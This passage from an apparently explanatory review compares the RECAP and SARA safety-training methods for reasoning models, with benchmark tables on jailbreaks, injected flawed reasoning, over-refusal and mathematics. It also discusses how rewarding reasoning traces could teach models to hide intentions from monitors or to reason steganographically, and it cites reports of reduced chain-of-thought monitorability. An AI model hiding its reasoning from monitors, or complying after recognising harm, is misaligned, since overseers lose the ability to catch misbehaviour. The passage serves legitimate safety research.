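| StrongReject, prefilled | 45.05 | 59.42 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 49.20 | 59.11 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 75.50 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 34.40 | 74.50 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
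| Fortress | 60.83 | 78.49 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 57.91 | 79.05 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| XSTest | 90.40 | 78.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.00 | 86.40 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| Fortress, harmless | 90.00 | 86.00 | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 93.20 | 95.00 | 97.60 |
| MATH500 | 81.00 | 81.80 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 86.40 | 87.20 | 88.80 | 90.00 |
| GSM8K | 90.32 | 90.74 | 93.71 | 93.72 | 95.20 | 95.86 | 97.19 | 97.77 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.00 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 70.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 86.67 |

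RECAP has a large effect on prefilled StrongReject, nearly the same for both models. Llama scores 79.23 after plain DAPO and 98.70 after RECAP, which corresponds to about 65 and 4 unsafe answers, respectively, on 313 requests. After RECAP, the injected reasoning lowers either model's score by only about a point compared with plain requests. RECAP has little room to improve scores on plain requests, where the two models already score 96.81 and 99.04 after DAPO.

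The jailbreak results are more surprising because those tests involve no injected reasoning. RECAP beat DAPO by 14 to 16 points on WildJailbreak and by 12 to 18 on Fortress. A jailbroken model writes its own compliant opening, so practice at abandoning such openings could plausibly carry over to jailbreaks. On Fortress, though, the Qwen model trained with RECAP finished only 1.1 points ahead of the one trained on STAR-1, or about six prompts in 500. RECAP's clear advantage over imitation in that comparison was on harmless requests, where the STAR-1 model scored ten points lower on XSTest.

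Peng and colleagues report that RECAP improves on DAPO by 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on over-refusal. These figures, like their earlier ones on borrowed reasoning, are averages of relative changes. The absolute gains are about 10, 15 and 6 points, and almost all of the gain on direct requests comes from the prefilled version.

The evidence that RECAP reduces over-refusal is weaker than the main comparison suggests. On XSTest, DAPO cut Llama's score from 90.40 to 78.00, while RECAP kept it at 91.87. For Qwen, the two methods tied at 96.80. Elsewhere in the paper, plain DAPO scored 89.20, 90.40 and 92.00 on the same Llama model with other rewards or training data, so the 78.00 looks unusually low. RECAP was steadier, scoring between 91 and 96 with its standard settings in every experiment on this model, which may be the more useful finding for a developer.

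Mathematics scores show that the safety training did no harm. They don't show much more. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so Llama's gain of 3.3 points over DAPO is one problem. The score is also lenient, because the researchers let the model try each problem 16 times, and the usual form of that measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. An appendix repeats the mathematics tests with three random seeds:

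| Test | Llama, DAPO | Llama, RECAP | Qwen, DAPO | Qwen, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.07 ± 0.76 | 84.33 ± 0.70 | 89.07 ± 0.65 | 89.73 ± 0.30 |
| GSM8K | 93.49 ± 0.31 | 93.50 ± 0.25 | 97.24 ± 0.25 | 97.88 ± 0.12 |
| AIME 2024 | 64.45 ± 3.85 | 72.22 ± 1.92 | 85.56 ± 1.92 | 85.56 ± 1.92 |

Here RECAP is ahead by about two AIME problems on Llama and level on Qwen. The MATH500 gaps are about as large as the spread between seeds. These averages also differ slightly from those in the main table, although its caption also describes three-run averages. The paper's introduction calls the mathematical gain an emerging benefit of the safety prefixes, but the appendix claims no causal mechanism.

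RECAP models wrote about as much text as DAPO models on most tests, and the paper presents the token budget as comparable. The exception is plain harmful requests, where the Qwen model's average output rose from 371 tokens to 554, mainly because its final answers doubled in length. That increase is small in absolute terms, and on GSM8K the output shrank by a fifth.

### How the scores change during training

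Peng and colleagues evaluated checkpoints throughout training and found that RECAP reached near-perfect safety on prefilled StrongReject within the first few hundred updates, while DAPO improved more slowly and levelled off lower. The test prefixes came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the training prefixes from a 7-billion-parameter one. Both belong to the same family of distilled Qwen models, so the test prefixes are only a modest step away from the training data.

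On WildJailbreak, DAPO led early in training, as one would expect of a method that uses all its harmful prompts as ordinary requests. Its progress then slowed, and RECAP overtook it. DAPO had probably run short of groups of responses that still contained failures, while the flawed prefixes kept producing such groups for RECAP.

The paper also offers a theorem. Let $\Delta_T$ be the difference in expected reward between a RECAP model and a DAPO model after $T$ updates, on a test in which a share $\beta$ of the prompts push the model into flawed reasoning. Under three assumptions,

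$$\Delta_T\;\ge\;\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\gamma(t)-\varepsilon(t)-\zeta(t)\big)-\mathcal{O}(\epsilon)$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is RECAP's improvement on such prompts at step $t$, $\varepsilon(t)$ is the error in its updates, $\zeta(t)$ is how much plain DAPO improves on the same prompts without training on them, and $\mathcal{O}(\epsilon)$ collects small remaining terms. One assumption is that RECAP does about as well as DAPO on ordinary prompts. Given that, the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. RECAP outperforms DAPO if its improvement on flawed openings, after subtracting errors, is larger than DAPO's incidental improvement on them.

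Peng and colleagues write that $\zeta(t)$ is typically near zero because DAPO never sees flawed openings, but their results suggest otherwise. DAPO raised Llama's score on prefilled StrongReject from 45.05 to 79.23, a gain of 34 points, compared with 54 for RECAP. For Qwen, the gains were 31 points with DAPO and 49 with RECAP. On both models, ordinary reinforcement learning with DAPO achieved almost two thirds of RECAP's gain without any flawed openings in training. The theorem still holds when $\zeta(t)$ is large, but it then guarantees a much smaller advantage for RECAP.

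### Ablations

To see which parts of the training method matter, the researchers retrained the Llama model many times on the 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts, leaving out the math problems. Only harmful requests received an opening in these runs. The table groups the runs by the setting that varies.

| Setting | StrongReject | Prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | Fortress, harmless |
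|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DAPO | 99.04 | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 | 92.00 |
| 25% of harmful prompts prefilled | 99.36 | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 | 94.40 |
| 50% | 98.72 | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 | 94.13 |
| 75% | 99.04 | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 | 90.40 |
| 100% | 98.72 | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 | 88.80 |
| Openings of 100 words | 97.12 | 92.97 | 73.85 | 79.77 | 92.40 | 94.80 |
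| 300 words | 99.35 | 96.81 | 79.45 | 82.44 | 92.00 | 91.60 |
| 500 words | 99.35 | 98.39 | 83.71 | 82.99 | 91.20 | 91.72 |
| 700 words | 98.72 | 97.12 | 80.55 | 86.45 | 86.80 | 87.20 |
| Unsafe openings | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 | 84.72 | 91.55 | 91.00 |
| No openings | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 | 70.87 | 92.00 | 92.29 |
| Safe openings | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 | 65.87 | 96.60 | 93.00 |

Peng and colleagues argue that prefilling every harmful prompt does worse than prefilling an intermediate share because a model that always receives an opening never practises starting safely by itself. The table only partly supports this. Raising the share from 75% to 100% lowered the score by about 5 points on WildJailbreak and 2.5 on Fortress, where the model writes its own opening. But the 100% run beat the 50% run on both, and it had the best score of the four on prefilled StrongReject. Scores on plain requests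 barely fell. Helpfulness is the stronger argument for the 50% share the researchers chose, because it was lowest on both harmless sets when every harmful prompt was prefilled.

Differences of a few points between neighbouring rows are weak evidence. The 50% run and the 500-word run seem to have the same settings, since 50% and 500 words are the paper's defaults, but their scores differ by 4.5 points on WildJailbreak and 2.6 on Fortress. The choice between 50% and 75% depends on gaps not much larger than these.

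Longer prefixes mostly helped up to 500 words. The researchers report that both safety and helpfulness fell at 700 words, probably because the model relied too heavily on the supplied text. Helpfulness fell by 4 to 5 points, but the safety results were mixed, since the Fortress score was the highest of the four lengths. Even 100-word prefixes gave Llama a score of 92.97 on the prefilled test, compared with 87.54 for plain DAPO.

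The clearest ablation replaced the unsafe openings with safe ones taken from STAR-1. Safety fell below plain DAPO by 26 points on StrongReject and 30 on WildJailbreak. When the reasoning already heads towards a refusal, the model only has to continue it to earn a high reward, so all 16 rollouts succeed and the model learns nothing from comparing them. That explains why safe openings don't help, but not entirely why they do so much damage. If half of the harmful prompts still came without an opening, as in the main recipe, the model should have learned a good deal from those. It may instead have come to depend on being given a safe opening.

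Since these runs never used refusing openings, they can't measure how much those openings contribute. With only unsafe openings, at the default share, Llama scored 92.00 on XSTest, about the same as with the full recipe.

One further experiment replaced Granite Guardian's graded score with its yes-or-no label. RECAP's lead over DAPO fell from 19 to 12 points on prefilled StrongReject and from 16 to 9 on WildJailbreak. A yes-or-no reward scores a half-refusal the same as a good answer, and it gives no training signal when all 16 rollouts in a group pass. Over-refusal scores were better with the yes-or-no label, at 95.20 on XSTest. Another experiment replaced DAPO with GRPO, and RECAP led plain GRPO by 19 points on prefilled StrongReject and 15 on WildJailbreak. The GRPO baseline's two StrongReject scores match the DAPO baseline's to the second decimal, so both sets may come from the same run.

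Another team's paper, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which introduced a method called SARA, repeated the comparison of RECAP with and without its flawed openings on distilled Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The openings again made the models more robust to injected reasoning. The paper describes the overall pattern as a trade-off that depends on the setting.

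### Checking the judges, and what the training costs

Every safety score above comes from a language model, and training on a classifier's reward could have taught the models to write answers that classifiers rate safe but people would not. To check this, Peng and colleagues had three people and three automatic judges score the same 250 answers from StrongReject and WildJailbreak. The people rated 82.0% of the DAPO answers and 92.8% of the RECAP answers safe. GPT-4o rated 82.4% and 93.6% safe, and the other two automatic judges were as close to the human ratings.

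They also computed Cohen's $\kappa$, which measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Against the majority vote of the three people, GPT-4o scored 0.83, Granite Guardian 0.80 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge 0.76. Because nearly nine in ten answers were safe, a $\kappa$ of 0.83 means that GPT-4o and the human majority agreed on roughly 96% of them. Granite Guardian's result matters most, because the RECAP models had trained on its scores and people still found their answers safer by the same margin. The check covered only final answers to harmful requests, not helpfulness scores or reasoning traces.

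Preparing the flawed openings takes little compute compared with training. It requires one small fine-tuning run, the refusing traces, and five sampled traces for each of about 500 harmful prompts, while a single pass over the corpus requires some 80,000 rollouts. The paper's claim of no additional training cost is therefore fair relative to DAPO. Reinforcement learning itself still takes a lot of compute. Training used 32 Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each for the Llama model and 64 for the Qwen model, with rollouts of up to 8,000 tokens. AdvChain, by contrast, needed about 40 supervised updates on 1,000 examples.

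RECAP's code was not public when Zhang and colleagues wrote the *Self-ReSET* paper in May 2026, so they rebuilt the method from its description to compare it with their own. They kept the 50% share, the 500-word length and the two sources of openings, but used their own reward and DAPO settings and made six passes over their own data, whereas Peng and colleagues made one. Their RECAP scores therefore come from a close variant of the original method.

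## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer: SARA

RECAP's reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can follow a harmful opening to the end of its reasoning, refuse in the answer, and still receive the full reward. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, by Xiangyu Zhou and colleagues at Wayne State University, measures how often this mismatch between reasoning and answer occurs. The paper's method, SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), keeps RECAP's flawed openings and the DAPO algorithm but, on harmful requests, bases half of the reward on the reasoning.

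In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to sabotage an airliner, and the supplied opening of the reasoning already begins a plan. A model trained with RECAP continues the plan, ends its reasoning with the thought that it would need authorisation, and then tells the user that sabotage is illegal and dangerous. A model trained with SARA also continues the plan at first, but then notes that the request is harmful and drops the plan. Both models have recovered if recovery means reaching a safe answer, and a user who sees only the answers could hardly tell them apart.

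### Measuring the reasoning separately from the answer

Zhou and colleagues use three measures. The first is the usual safety score for final answers, judged by the classifier Qwen3Guard. The second, the safety-aware rate, is the percentage of traces with at least one sentence that recognises the request as harmful and refuses, stops or redirects because of it. OpenAI's open classification model gpt-oss-safeguard-20B judges each sentence from only the request and the sentence itself. A sentence that mentions a danger but continues with the plan doesn't count.

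The third measure is the rate at which reasoning and answer disagree. Let $s(y_{\text{ans}})$ be 1 if the answer is safe and 0 otherwise. Let $r(y_{\text{cot}})$ be 1 if the trace contains a safety-aware sentence or if Qwen3Guard rates the whole trace safe. The disagreement rate is then

$$\text{DSAR}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[\,r(y_{\text{cot}})\neq s(y_{\text{ans}})\,]\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two labels differ, and the average runs over the test requests. The whole-trace rating covers reasoning that stays harmless without ever naming the harm. For example, one user wanted help telling peers of other races, ages and genders not to talk to him. The model never called the request harmful in its trace, but all its ideas were about including people.

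A trace needs only one safety-aware sentence to count as safe, even if it also contains substantial harmful planning. A low disagreement rate can also mean that the reasoning and answer are both unsafe. After a flawed opening, the original distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen had a lower disagreement rate than the version fine-tuned on SafeChain (25.56% against 32.91%), although the original's answers were less safe.

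DSAR stands for Deceptive Safety Alignment Rate, and the paper calls any disagreement between the two classifier labels deceptive. Researchers usually reserve deceptive alignment for a model that appears aligned while it pursues a different objective. A label mismatch can't show that the model has such an objective or intends to mislead. The model may have rejected the harmful plan only when it began to write the answer, or one of the classifiers may have been wrong. A harmful plan followed by a refusal also conceals nothing from anyone who can read the trace.

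Three people labelled 100 outputs from the 14-billion-parameter model to check the classifiers. The automatic pipeline matched the majority label on 92 of them, and the labellers disputed 3 of the 18 cases it had marked as disagreements. All 100 outputs were responses to plain requests, so the check doesn't cover reasoning that continues from a flawed opening, where disagreement is usually highest.

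### Five models with and without a flawed opening

The tests used the 313 StrongReject requests and 500 harmful requests from SafeChain. The flawed openings were a little over 100 tokens long, and the distilled Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters wrote most of the text. The second column in each pair gives the result after the opening.

| Model | Test | Safe answers (%) | after opening | Safety-aware traces (%) | after opening | Disagreement (%) | after opening |
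|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 8B | StrongReject | 99.36 | 97.44 | 89.10 | 52.10 | 5.75 | 37.38 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | StrongReject | 53.04 | 50.16 | 49.80 | 39.30 | 23.64 | 28.75 |
| Distilled Qwen3 8B | StrongReject | 99.36 | 87.86 | 90.70 | 53.40 | 2.56 | 33.23 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | StrongReject | 61.02 | 53.67 | 65.80 | 32.90 | 26.20 | 25.56 |
| gpt-oss-20B | StrongReject | 100 | 98.72 | 99.00 | 97.80 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
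| Gemma 4, 8B | SafeChain | 72.40 | 65.60 | 63.60 | 29.00 | 20.80 | 31.20 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | SafeChain | 57.20 | 56.80 | 26.20 | 11.60 | 22.40 | 26.20 |
| Distilled Qwen3 8B | SafeChain | 79.80 | 61.20 | 56.60 | 22.20 | 15.00 | 34.40 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | SafeChain | 64.00 | 59.80 | 33.80 | 13.40 | 20.20 | 22.00 |
| gpt-oss-20B | SafeChain | 91.00 | 83.40 | 83.20 | 77.60 | 5.80 | 10.80 |

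Gemma 4 has the clearest gap between reasoning and answer. On StrongReject, the opening lowered its safety score by only two points, but the share of traces in which it recognised the harm fell from 89.10% to 52.10%. Evaluating only the answers would have revealed almost no damage. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was the only model whose reasoning largely withstood the opening.

According to the paper's text, disagreement rose for every model after the opening, but it rose in only nine of the table's ten rows. The exception is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on StrongReject, whose rate fell slightly from 26.20% to 25.56% (82 requests to 80). The opening halved that model's safety-aware rate, but it also made the answers less safe, and an unsafe answer after unsafe reasoning counts as agreement.

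The model can also reason about safety and still give an unsafe answer. On plain StrongReject requests, 65.80% of the same model's traces contained a safety-aware sentence, but only 61.02% of its answers were safe. At least 4.78% of responses therefore had a safety-aware sentence in the trace and an unsafe answer. Yong and Bach also found models that described a request as harmful and answered it anyway.

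Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to training that rewards only the answer, and they looked for support in the models' activations. They compared activations for harmful and harmless requests just before the reasoning starts and just before the answer starts. The activations for the two kinds of request were much further apart before the answer. In a two-dimensional projection of gpt-oss-20B's activations, the distance between their centres was 15 before the reasoning and 64 before the answer.

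This is weak evidence about the cause. gpt-oss-20B has a wide gap of this kind but almost no disagreement. Activations at the last token also largely reflect which token comes next. Reasoning traces tend to begin alike whatever the request, while answers begin with either a refusal or help, so one would expect a wider separation at the answer under any training. The researchers also reached the start of the answer by making the model skip its reasoning, which leaves out the stage the theory is about.

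### The reward

For a harmful request, SARA computes the reward of a rollout as

$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{cot}}\,R_{\text{SA}}+\tfrac12\,R_{\text{ans}},\qquad R_{\text{SA}}=1-\frac{k^*}{N}$$

$R_{\text{cot}}$ and $R_{\text{ans}}$ are Granite Guardian's safety scores for the trace and the answer, each between 0 and 1. $N$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k^*$ is the position of the first safety-aware sentence, counting from 0. The sentence judge that computes the safety-aware rate also finds $k^*$. If it finds no such sentence, $k^*$ equals $N$ and $R_{\text{SA}}$ is 0. Zhou and colleagues added $R_{\text{SA}}$ because a trace that leans towards compliance without giving explicit instructions can still get a moderate score from Granite Guardian.

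Suppose a trace has 20 sentences, the model first recognises the harm at position 4, the trace scores 0.9 and the answer scores 1. Then $R_{\text{SA}}=1-4/20=0.8$, and the reward is $0.5\times0.9\times0.8+0.5\times1=0.86$. The table compares this rollout with two others under SARA and under an answer-only reward.

| Rollout | $R_{\text{cot}}$ | $R_{\text{SA}}$ | $R_{\text{ans}}$ | SARA reward | Answer-only reward |
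|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm at position 4, refuses | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Never recognises the harm, refuses | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recognises the harm at once, then gives a harmful answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

If a group of four rollouts contains two like the first row and two like the second, an answer-only reward gives all four a 1 and the model learns nothing from them. Under SARA, the mean reward is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the two rollouts that recognise the harm get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. Reasoning rewards can therefore keep training the model on requests it already answers safely.

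In the last two rows, SARA gives the same reward to a safe answer after oblivious reasoning and to a harmful answer after perfect reasoning. This is a weakness because a model can make its answers less safe without losing reward if its reasoning improves enough. No term in the formula compares the reasoning with the answer, although the paper describes the method as enforcing consistency between them.

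The position term also depends on the length of the trace. If the model recognises the harm at position 4 in a trace of 40 sentences instead of 20, $R_{\text{SA}}$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the reward rises to about 0.91. Padding the trace after the recognition would therefore slightly increase the reward.

The paper doesn't explicitly state whether the sentence count includes the injected opening. Its objective sums only over tokens in sampled rollouts, and it treats the prefilled prompts as part of the training data, so the update probably excludes the injected text, as in RECAP. The paper also describes the reasoning reward as acting on the generated continuation, which suggests that the sentence count starts there too. If the count did include, for example, five injected sentences, the recognition in the example would move to position 9 of 25, $R_{\text{SA}}$ would be 0.64 and the reward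 would be about 0.79. Every rollout from the same opening would lose reward similarly, so their ranking would change little.

For harmless requests, SARA's reward depends only on the answer. A distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scores the answer from 0 (no refusal) to 10 (full refusal), and the reward is 1 minus a tenth of that score.

### SARA against RECAP

Zhou and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter distilled Qwen3 and the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen on 1,000 harmful requests from SafeChain and 1,000 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals. Half of the prompts came with a flawed opening. Training consisted of one pass over the data with four rollouts per prompt. It updated only a small set of added parameters and took five or six processor-hours per model.

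Their RECAP baseline used the same 2,000 prompts and settings. This experiment was much smaller than the one by Peng and colleagues, who used 5,000 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. The table gives percentages. For XSTest and OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests, the figure is the share of requests the model answered.

| Test | 8B, untrained | 8B, RECAP | 8B, SARA | 14B, untrained | 14B, RECAP | 14B, SARA |
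|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject after an opening, safe answers | 87.86 | 99.40 | 97.44 | 53.67 | 99.04 | 95.85 |
| Same test, safety-aware traces | 53.40 | 57.80 | 75.10 | 32.90 | 70.90 | 77.00 |
| Same test, disagreement | 33.23 | 29.07 | 14.70 | 25.56 | 19.49 | 15.34 |
| Plain SafeChain requests, safe answers | 79.80 | 98.80 | 95.40 | 64.00 | 96.60 | 95.00 |
| Same test, safety-aware traces | 56.60 | 71.00 | 72.80 | 33.80 | 75.80 | 80.40 |
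| Same test, disagreement | 15.00 | 3.70 | 3.60 | 20.20 | 4.20 | 5.40 |
| OR-Bench, harmless | 67.55 | 67.02 | 91.21 | 97.80 | 99.62 | 96.82 |
| XSTest, harmless | 66.45 | 76.00 | 88.00 | 92.67 | 93.00 | 93.78 |
| GSM8K | 85.44 | 86.13 | 86.28 | 81.58 | 81.73 | 81.27 |

After a flawed opening, the 8-billion-parameter model recognised the harm in 75.1% of its traces when trained with SARA and 57.8% when trained with RECAP. RECAP had raised the safety score to 99.40 but the safety-aware rate by only 4.4 points, so most of its recovery on this model happened without explicit recognition of the harm. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two methods was only 6 points.

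Models trained with SARA gave more harmful answers than those trained with RECAP in all four comparisons. After an opening, the smaller model gave 8 harmful answers to 313 requests with SARA and 2 with RECAP, and the larger model gave 13 and 3. On 500 plain SafeChain requests, the smaller model gave 23 with SARA and 6 with RECAP, and the larger model gave 25 and 17. These shares are small, but for a developer whose users see only the answers, SARA would improve the hidden reasoning while making the answers less safe.

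SARA reduced over-refusal on the smaller model, which answered 91.21% of OR-Bench requests, compared with 67.02% under RECAP. The reasoning reward doesn't apply to harmless requests, so this gain must be indirect. Perhaps learning to explain what is wrong with harmful requests also helps a model recognize harmless ones. The larger model didn't show the gain, but it already answered nearly all harmless requests.

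The test openings came from the same procedure as the training openings, and SARA's main score comes from the judge that supplied part of its reward. To address the second problem, Zhou and colleagues remeasured the safety-aware rate with two judges that had no part in training, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen2.5-32B. With these judges, SARA's lead over RECAP on the smaller model after an opening was 15.3 and 18.2 points, close to the original 17.3. On plain requests, RECAP scored slightly higher with one of the two judges. The improvement in reasoning is therefore probably not specific to one judge, although all three judges are language models and could miss the same problems.

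### Which parts of the training matter

In an ablation on the 8-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues replaced the full reward with each of its ingredients.

| Reward for harmful requests | After an opening: safe answers | safety-aware traces | disagreement | Plain requests: safe answers | safety-aware traces | disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (RECAP) | 99.4 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 98.8 | 71.0 | 3.7 |
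| Trace safety only ($R_{\text{cot}}$) | 99.4 | 64.2 | 15.6 | 97.4 | 65.4 | 4.0 |
| Early recognition only ($R_{\text{SA}}$) | 93.3 | 71.6 | 18.5 | 87.4 | 71.4 | 8.2 |
| Full SARA reward | 97.4 | 75.1 | 14.7 | 95.4 | 72.8 | 3.6 |

Rewarding only the overall safety of the trace gave almost the same disagreement rate as full SARA after an opening, and kept answers as safe as RECAP's. This simpler reward looks like the better choice if the main goal is for reasoning and answer to match. The recognition term raises the safety-aware rate by about 11 points but lowers answer safety by two points.

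Rewarding early recognition alone gave a worrying result. On plain requests, the model trained this way recognised the harm about as often as the RECAP model, but 12.6% of its answers were harmful, against 1.2% for RECAP. Training had taught it to write that a request was harmful, but its answers followed from that recognition less reliably.

The researchers also trained SARA without flawed openings. When tested with a flawed opening, the version trained on them did better on both models. On the smaller model, it recognised the harm in 75.1% of traces, compared with 62.9%, and its safety score was 97.4, compared with 92.1. On requests without an opening, it did worse. The safety-aware rate fell from 89.0% to 72.8% on the smaller model and from 90.2% to 80.4% on the larger one, while the safety score fell by 2.4 and 0.2 points respectively. This may be because the model gets less practice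 at starting its own reasoning, which is the reason Peng and colleagues gave for not prefilling every harmful prompt.

Without openings, SARA led RECAP in recognising harm in plain requests by 13.8 points on the smaller model and 8.6 on the larger. With openings, the lead shrank to 1.8 and 4.6 points. The two parts of SARA therefore partly work against each other on plain requests.

### Rewarded reasoning and monitoring

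Developers read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour, and rewarding a trace for how it reads could make it less useful for this. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that leaves this out. If training penalises traces that contain such an intention, the model can lower the penalty equally by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, so training may produce either result.

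SARA creates this kind of pressure. A model earns most of the reasoning reward if it writes a suitable sentence early and writes nothing that Granite Guardian flags as unsafe, whether or not that sentence affects the answer. A high safety-aware rate after such training is also weaker evidence that the model has recovered in its reasoning, because the training rewarded the same sentences that the rate counts.

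SARA has two graders that read the model's reasoning. However, OpenAI's reinforcement learning guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Zhou and colleagues mention the risk only in their survey of related work. They cite *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) for the point that reasoning can become obfuscated under optimisation pressure. They also cite Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), where models whose reasoning was supervised during training learned steganographic reasoning, meaning reasoning that carries a hidden message.

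The concern has become more pressing with recent models. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's safety card for GPT-6 Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI's safety overview of Astra adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding rests largely on tests that instructed the model to do so. The decrease alone doesn't show what caused it, so it isn't evidence against reasoning rewards in particular, but it leaves developers with less monitorability to lose.

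SARA's reward may change more than the wording of the reasoning. Rewarding only the safety of the trace raised the share of safe answers after an opening from 87.9% to 99.4%, although no grader looked at the answers to harmful requests. Purely cosmetic changes to the reasoning should not have affected the answers. This argument is good but incomplete, because the update reinforces whole rollouts, so answers would improve even if safe traces and safe answers merely tended to occur together.

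They could also point out that current models seem bad at disguising their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test that gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. DeepSeek-R1 complied 0.1% of the time and most other models less than 10%, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered the rate further. Both SARA models are distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning models. But a model's failure to follow an instruction is weak evidence of what it can learn from thousands of rewarded examples, because training changes the model itself and doesn't depend on it following instructions.

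A more modest defence is that SARA's training applies little pressure and has a narrow target. It lasts about 60 updates and rewards the model for recognising harm already visible in the user's request, which a monitor can find without the trace. Traces matter most for monitoring when models carry out long tasks with tools, and Zhou and colleagues say that their work doesn't cover tool use or long-horizon deception. To test whether SARA's training would make those traces less informative, one could give a SARA model and a RECAP model tasks that tempt them to cheat, and count how often a monitor reading their reasoning catches each one.

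Training with flawed openings improves the reasoning somewhat even when no grader reads it. In Zhou and colleagues' RECAP runs on the 14-billion-parameter model, it raised the safety-aware rate after an opening from 53.7% to 70.9% and cut disagreement from 34.5% to 19.5%, not far from SARA's 15.3%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, disagreement fell only from 35.5% to 29.1%, about twice SARA's rate. A developer who follows OpenAI's recommendation could still use the safety-aware rate for evaluation, and it would remain a useful measure because the model had never trained on it.

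## Whether recovery carries over to attacks not used in training

A model trained to recover from flawed openings might learn to reject harmful reasoning in general, or it might learn to react to features of the training openings, such as their style. Finding out which it learned requires testing it on attacks that differ from the training data. For reasoning models, most of the evidence comes from RECAP. Peng and colleagues tested it on openings from other models, on traces that an attacker controls completely, and on jailbreak messages with no injected reasoning. The benefit shrinks as the attacks become less like the training data, but it doesn't disappear.

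### Openings from other models

In the main RECAP experiments, the training and test openings came from two models in the same family. To test a larger change of source, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice, once with the usual openings and once with openings from Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. The prefilled test used openings from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, so in the second run the training and test openings came from different families.

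| Training of Qwen3-4B | StrongReject | Prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | Fortress, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 95.60 | 80.21 | 80.72 | 74.45 | 72.11 | 73.30 |
| RECAP, Qwen openings | 99.82 | 99.68 | 90.65 | 84.48 | 91.00 | 92.80 |
| RECAP, Llama openings | 99.68 | 99.68 | 89.88 | 84.00 | 91.15 | 92.80 |

Each RECAP model gave about one harmful answer to the 313 prefilled requests, against about 62 for DAPO, and the two models' scores never differ by more than a point. Peng and colleagues conclude that a developer could generate flawed openings once and reuse them for models from other families. The result rules out the simplest concern, that the model had memorised one family's style. But both sets of openings have the same kind of flaw, fluent reasoning that heads towards complying with an openly harmful request.

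Plain reinforcement learning with DAPO only slightly improved Qwen3-4B's resistance to unsafe openings. In the earlier experiment on borrowed reasoning, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 76.68 after an unsafe opening. If this is the same version of the model, DAPO raised its score by less than 4 points, compared with 34 for the distilled Llama. Qwen3-4B already refused 95% of plain harmful requests, so DAPO had few failures to learn from.

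The prefill scores in the SARA paper, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, provide little evidence about transfer. The training and test openings come from the same procedure and all begin with the same fixed sentence, which a model could learn to use as a cue to recover. AdvChain's hijacking test also provides little evidence about transfer because it closely resembles AdvChain's training data.

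### When the attacker controls the whole trace

Peng and colleagues describe two further tests of RECAP as adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with the defence in mind. In the strictest version, the attacker also tries variations against the defended model until one works. The two tests are adaptive only in the weaker sense. The researchers designed them to get around the model's self-correction, but used text from a weaker model and did not search for text that would defeat RECAP.

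In the first test, the flawed reasoning replaces the whole trace, so the model has to answer without reasoning itself. In the second, the researchers insert a flawed opening, let the model reason and answer, tell it to start over, and insert the flawed opening again. The table gives safety scores on StrongReject. The models in the repeated test are probably the distilled Llamas, because DAPO's score with one opening matches the Llama's score in the main results.

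| Test | Model | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace replaced | Distilled Llama 8B | 70.29 | 98.08 |
| Whole trace replaced | Distilled Qwen 14B | 73.48 | 96.49 |
| Opening inserted once | not stated | 79.23 | 98.72 |
| Opening inserted twice | not stated | 70.29 | 98.08 |
| Opening inserted three times | not stated | 69.65 | 97.44 |

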